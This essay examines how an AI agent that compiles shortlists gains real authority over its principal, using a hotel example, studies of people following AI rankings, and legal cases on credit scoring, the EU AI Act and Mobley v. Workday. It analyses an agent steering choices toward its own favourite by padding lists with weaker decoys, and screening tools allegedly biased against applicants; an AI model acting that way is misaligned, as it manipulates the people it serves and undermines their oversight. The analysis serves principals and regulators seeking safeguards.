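The traveller ranks the four hotels A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and the agent's favourite is C. When asked for two hotels, the agent offers C and D, and she picks C. When asked for three, it has to include A or B. It offers B, C and D, and she picks B. She gets A only if she sees all four.

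A shortlist of two is no better for her here than having to accept C, because the agent can fill the second place with an option she likes less. With a shortlist of k options, the agent can get any option that isn't among the principal's k − 1 worst. If an employer has 100 applicants and asks for a shortlist of five, the list guarantees only that she will hire someone better than the four worst. If the agent's favourite is equally likely to be anywhere in her ranking, the agent gets its way 96% of the time. She would need a shortlist of 51 to reduce that to 50%.

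This worst case assumes an agent that knows the employer's preferences and uses them to pick decoys. An agent that listed its own five favourites would do less damage. Even if its preferences were unrelated to hers, the best of the five would on average be about 17th in her ranking, whereas with decoys she would end up with a candidate near the middle of it.

However, the hotel agent doesn't need a strategy to produce these shortlists. C and D pay it the most commission, and B comes third, so a program that sorted hotels by commission would produce the same shortlists without any information about the traveller. This matters because the language models Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested were biased when told to be but rarely strategic.

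Longer lists also take longer to read. In the hotel example, the traveller should look at all four hotels if assessing each one after the first lowers her payoff by less than 1⅔, and accept the agent's single suggestion if it lowers her payoff by more. A list of two or three is never best in this example, but it could be with more hotels or different values.

### Looking at what the agent rejected

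The traveller can do better by asking the agent for two hotels and then looking at one of the two it left out, chosen at random. If the agent offers C and D, she also sees either A or B, and gets 9 on average. The agent does no better by offering B with C or D, because she then finds A half the time and otherwise takes B. She looks at three hotels, as she would with a shortlist of three, but gets an average of 9 instead of 8 because the agent can't control which hotel is drawn.

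The employer with 100 applicants can do the same. Even if the agent has shortlisted the five worst, the best of five others drawn at random will rank 16th of the 100 on average. She has to be able to open any of the 95 rejected applications, though she doesn't have to read them all, and someone other than the agent has to make the draw.

Checking which options an AI left out is easier in hiring, where the system keeps every application, than in a hotel search, where the agent finds the options itself. A log of rejected hotels won't include those the agent never looked up. The traveller could run a quick search on another site, or set the filter herself by asking for every hotel under $200 within a mile of the station. The agent then has little discretion over the list, but she doesn't benefit from what it knows about hotels just outside those limits.

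Asking the same agent for a different shortlist may not help. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that a language model that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers keep the right to sign off. The model's developer shares in that authority, because the developer's training limits which recommendations the model will make. Park tested Meta's Llama before and after this training, along with OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, on 20 scenarios with two options each. After training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to, and the commercial models were at least as rigid.

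Some of this rigidity is deliberate, because it keeps models from recommending harmful actions. But a manager can't remove the unwanted part by rewriting the prompt. She would have to get options from another source, such as a staff member or another developer's model.

### How far people follow a ranking

People are often influenced by an agent's opinion of the options they see, although the hotel example assumes that the traveller ignores it. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington reported an experiment in 2025 in which 528 people screened job candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and signalled race through names and group memberships. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of all races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants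 favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

These participants lost little by following the AI, because the candidates were similarly qualified. The 90% figure therefore probably overstates how readily a recruiter would pass over someone obviously stronger. But participants could at least see the candidates the AI hadn't recommended. A recruiter who sees only the applicants that passed a filter can't choose anyone else, however independent her judgement is.

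An older study of hotel bookings suggests that rankings work mainly by directing attention. In *The Power of Rankings*, Raluca Ursu used data from Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in random order. Users were more likely to click on hotels near the top, but after they clicked, a hotel's position no longer affected whether they booked it. Users may have been able to judge the hotels for themselves because hotels differ visibly in price and location, while Wilson's participants had little else to go on. If so, looking further down the list is a good remedy for a ranking's influence mainly when the options are easy to compare.

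### A credit score that counts as a decision

If the law regulates only decisions, a company can try to avoid it by describing its product as preparation for a decision. Aghion and Tirole mention a growing view among legal specialists that liability should depend partly on real authority. On this view, a parent company should bear more responsibility for a subsidiary if it has only a few, because it can control each one more closely.

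The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar question in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. Someone refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score, and SCHUFA declined to explain fully. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it made no such decision, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

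The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the agency that understood the score would not owe the applicant an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank usually could not give one.

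The main difficulty is that SCHUFA's obligations now depend on how its customers use its scores. One bank may treat a score as decisive while another treats the same score as one factor among ten, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. The Court also didn't say how much reliance counts as strong. Counting how often banks overrule a low score would help, and Aghion and Tirole suggest a similar count as one measure of real authority. But a bank might follow the scores nearly every time because they are accurate.

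That objection matters more for judging the bank than for protecting the applicant, who needs an explanation even if the score is usually right. The ruling doesn't ban such scores. Automated decisions remain lawful, with safeguards, if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

The same reasoning seems to apply to shortlists. An applicant left off a list by the software has no chance unless somebody looks at the rejected applications, while a person with a low credit score might still find a bank willing to lend.

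### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, among them filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers of such systems have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following:

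- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- carry out a task that prepares for an assessment.

The argument for the exemption is that a tool can be part of a sensitive process without affecting its result. The Act's examples include software that finds duplicate applications or translates documents. Applying every high-risk requirement to such software would cost money and protect hardly anyone.

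The argument against exempting "preparatory" tasks is that the word describes when a task happens, and an early task can have a large effect. A search tool that finds relevant documents for an official may determine which ones the official reads. Providers also assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, although they must document their reasoning and register the system.

The Act largely prevents this for shortlists of people. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the high-risk list, even if its task is preparatory. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's likely performance at work, so a program that ranks applicants by suitability would almost certainly not qualify for the exemption. Shortlisting hotels or software suppliers generally isn't on the list, so the principal has to protect herself there.

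These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that moves the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027.

### Screening job applicants in the United States

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a company that sells screening software can be liable for discrimination when employers make the hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

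Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the main claims to continue, because federal law also covers an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools were "participating in the decision-making process". Judge Rita Lin contrasted these tools with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because the employer chose the criterion and the software only applies it. The traveller who sets her own hotel filter is in much the same position as that employer.

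The judge added that if the law treated software differently from people, an outside recruiter could escape discrimination law by selling a program that did the same work. She also imagined a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. An employer that didn't know this wouldn't be discriminating intentionally, so without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. However, she dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally, because he hadn't alleged facts that supported it.

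In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants aged forty and over join an age-discrimination claim against Workday. Workday said that it made no recommendations, that employers could switch off its AI features, and that its software couldn't reject anyone without some involvement by the employer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California replied in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that participating in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. One Workday feature rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and passing a "low" rating to the employer could count as participating. The order left open whether passing on a "good" or "fair" rating would count too.

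The court also treated the harm as occurring at the screening stage. Applicants who want the court to stop the practice don't have to show that they would have got the job, only that biased recommendations prevented them from competing on equal terms and that they intend to apply again. This fits the shortlist example, where the agent causes the harm before the principal chooses. But it could also make a vendor answerable for ratings that employers never looked at.

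In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the later additions to the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One is a claim that the software picks up signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment history. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools consider only qualifications.

No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of applicants and asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group. More than 15,000 people had joined that group. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would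 have to examine each job separately. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because people who are rejected almost everywhere will report similar outcomes from both groups. A better test would use the software to score old applications to employers that had the features off, then check whether people with low scores did better there than at employers that could see the scores.
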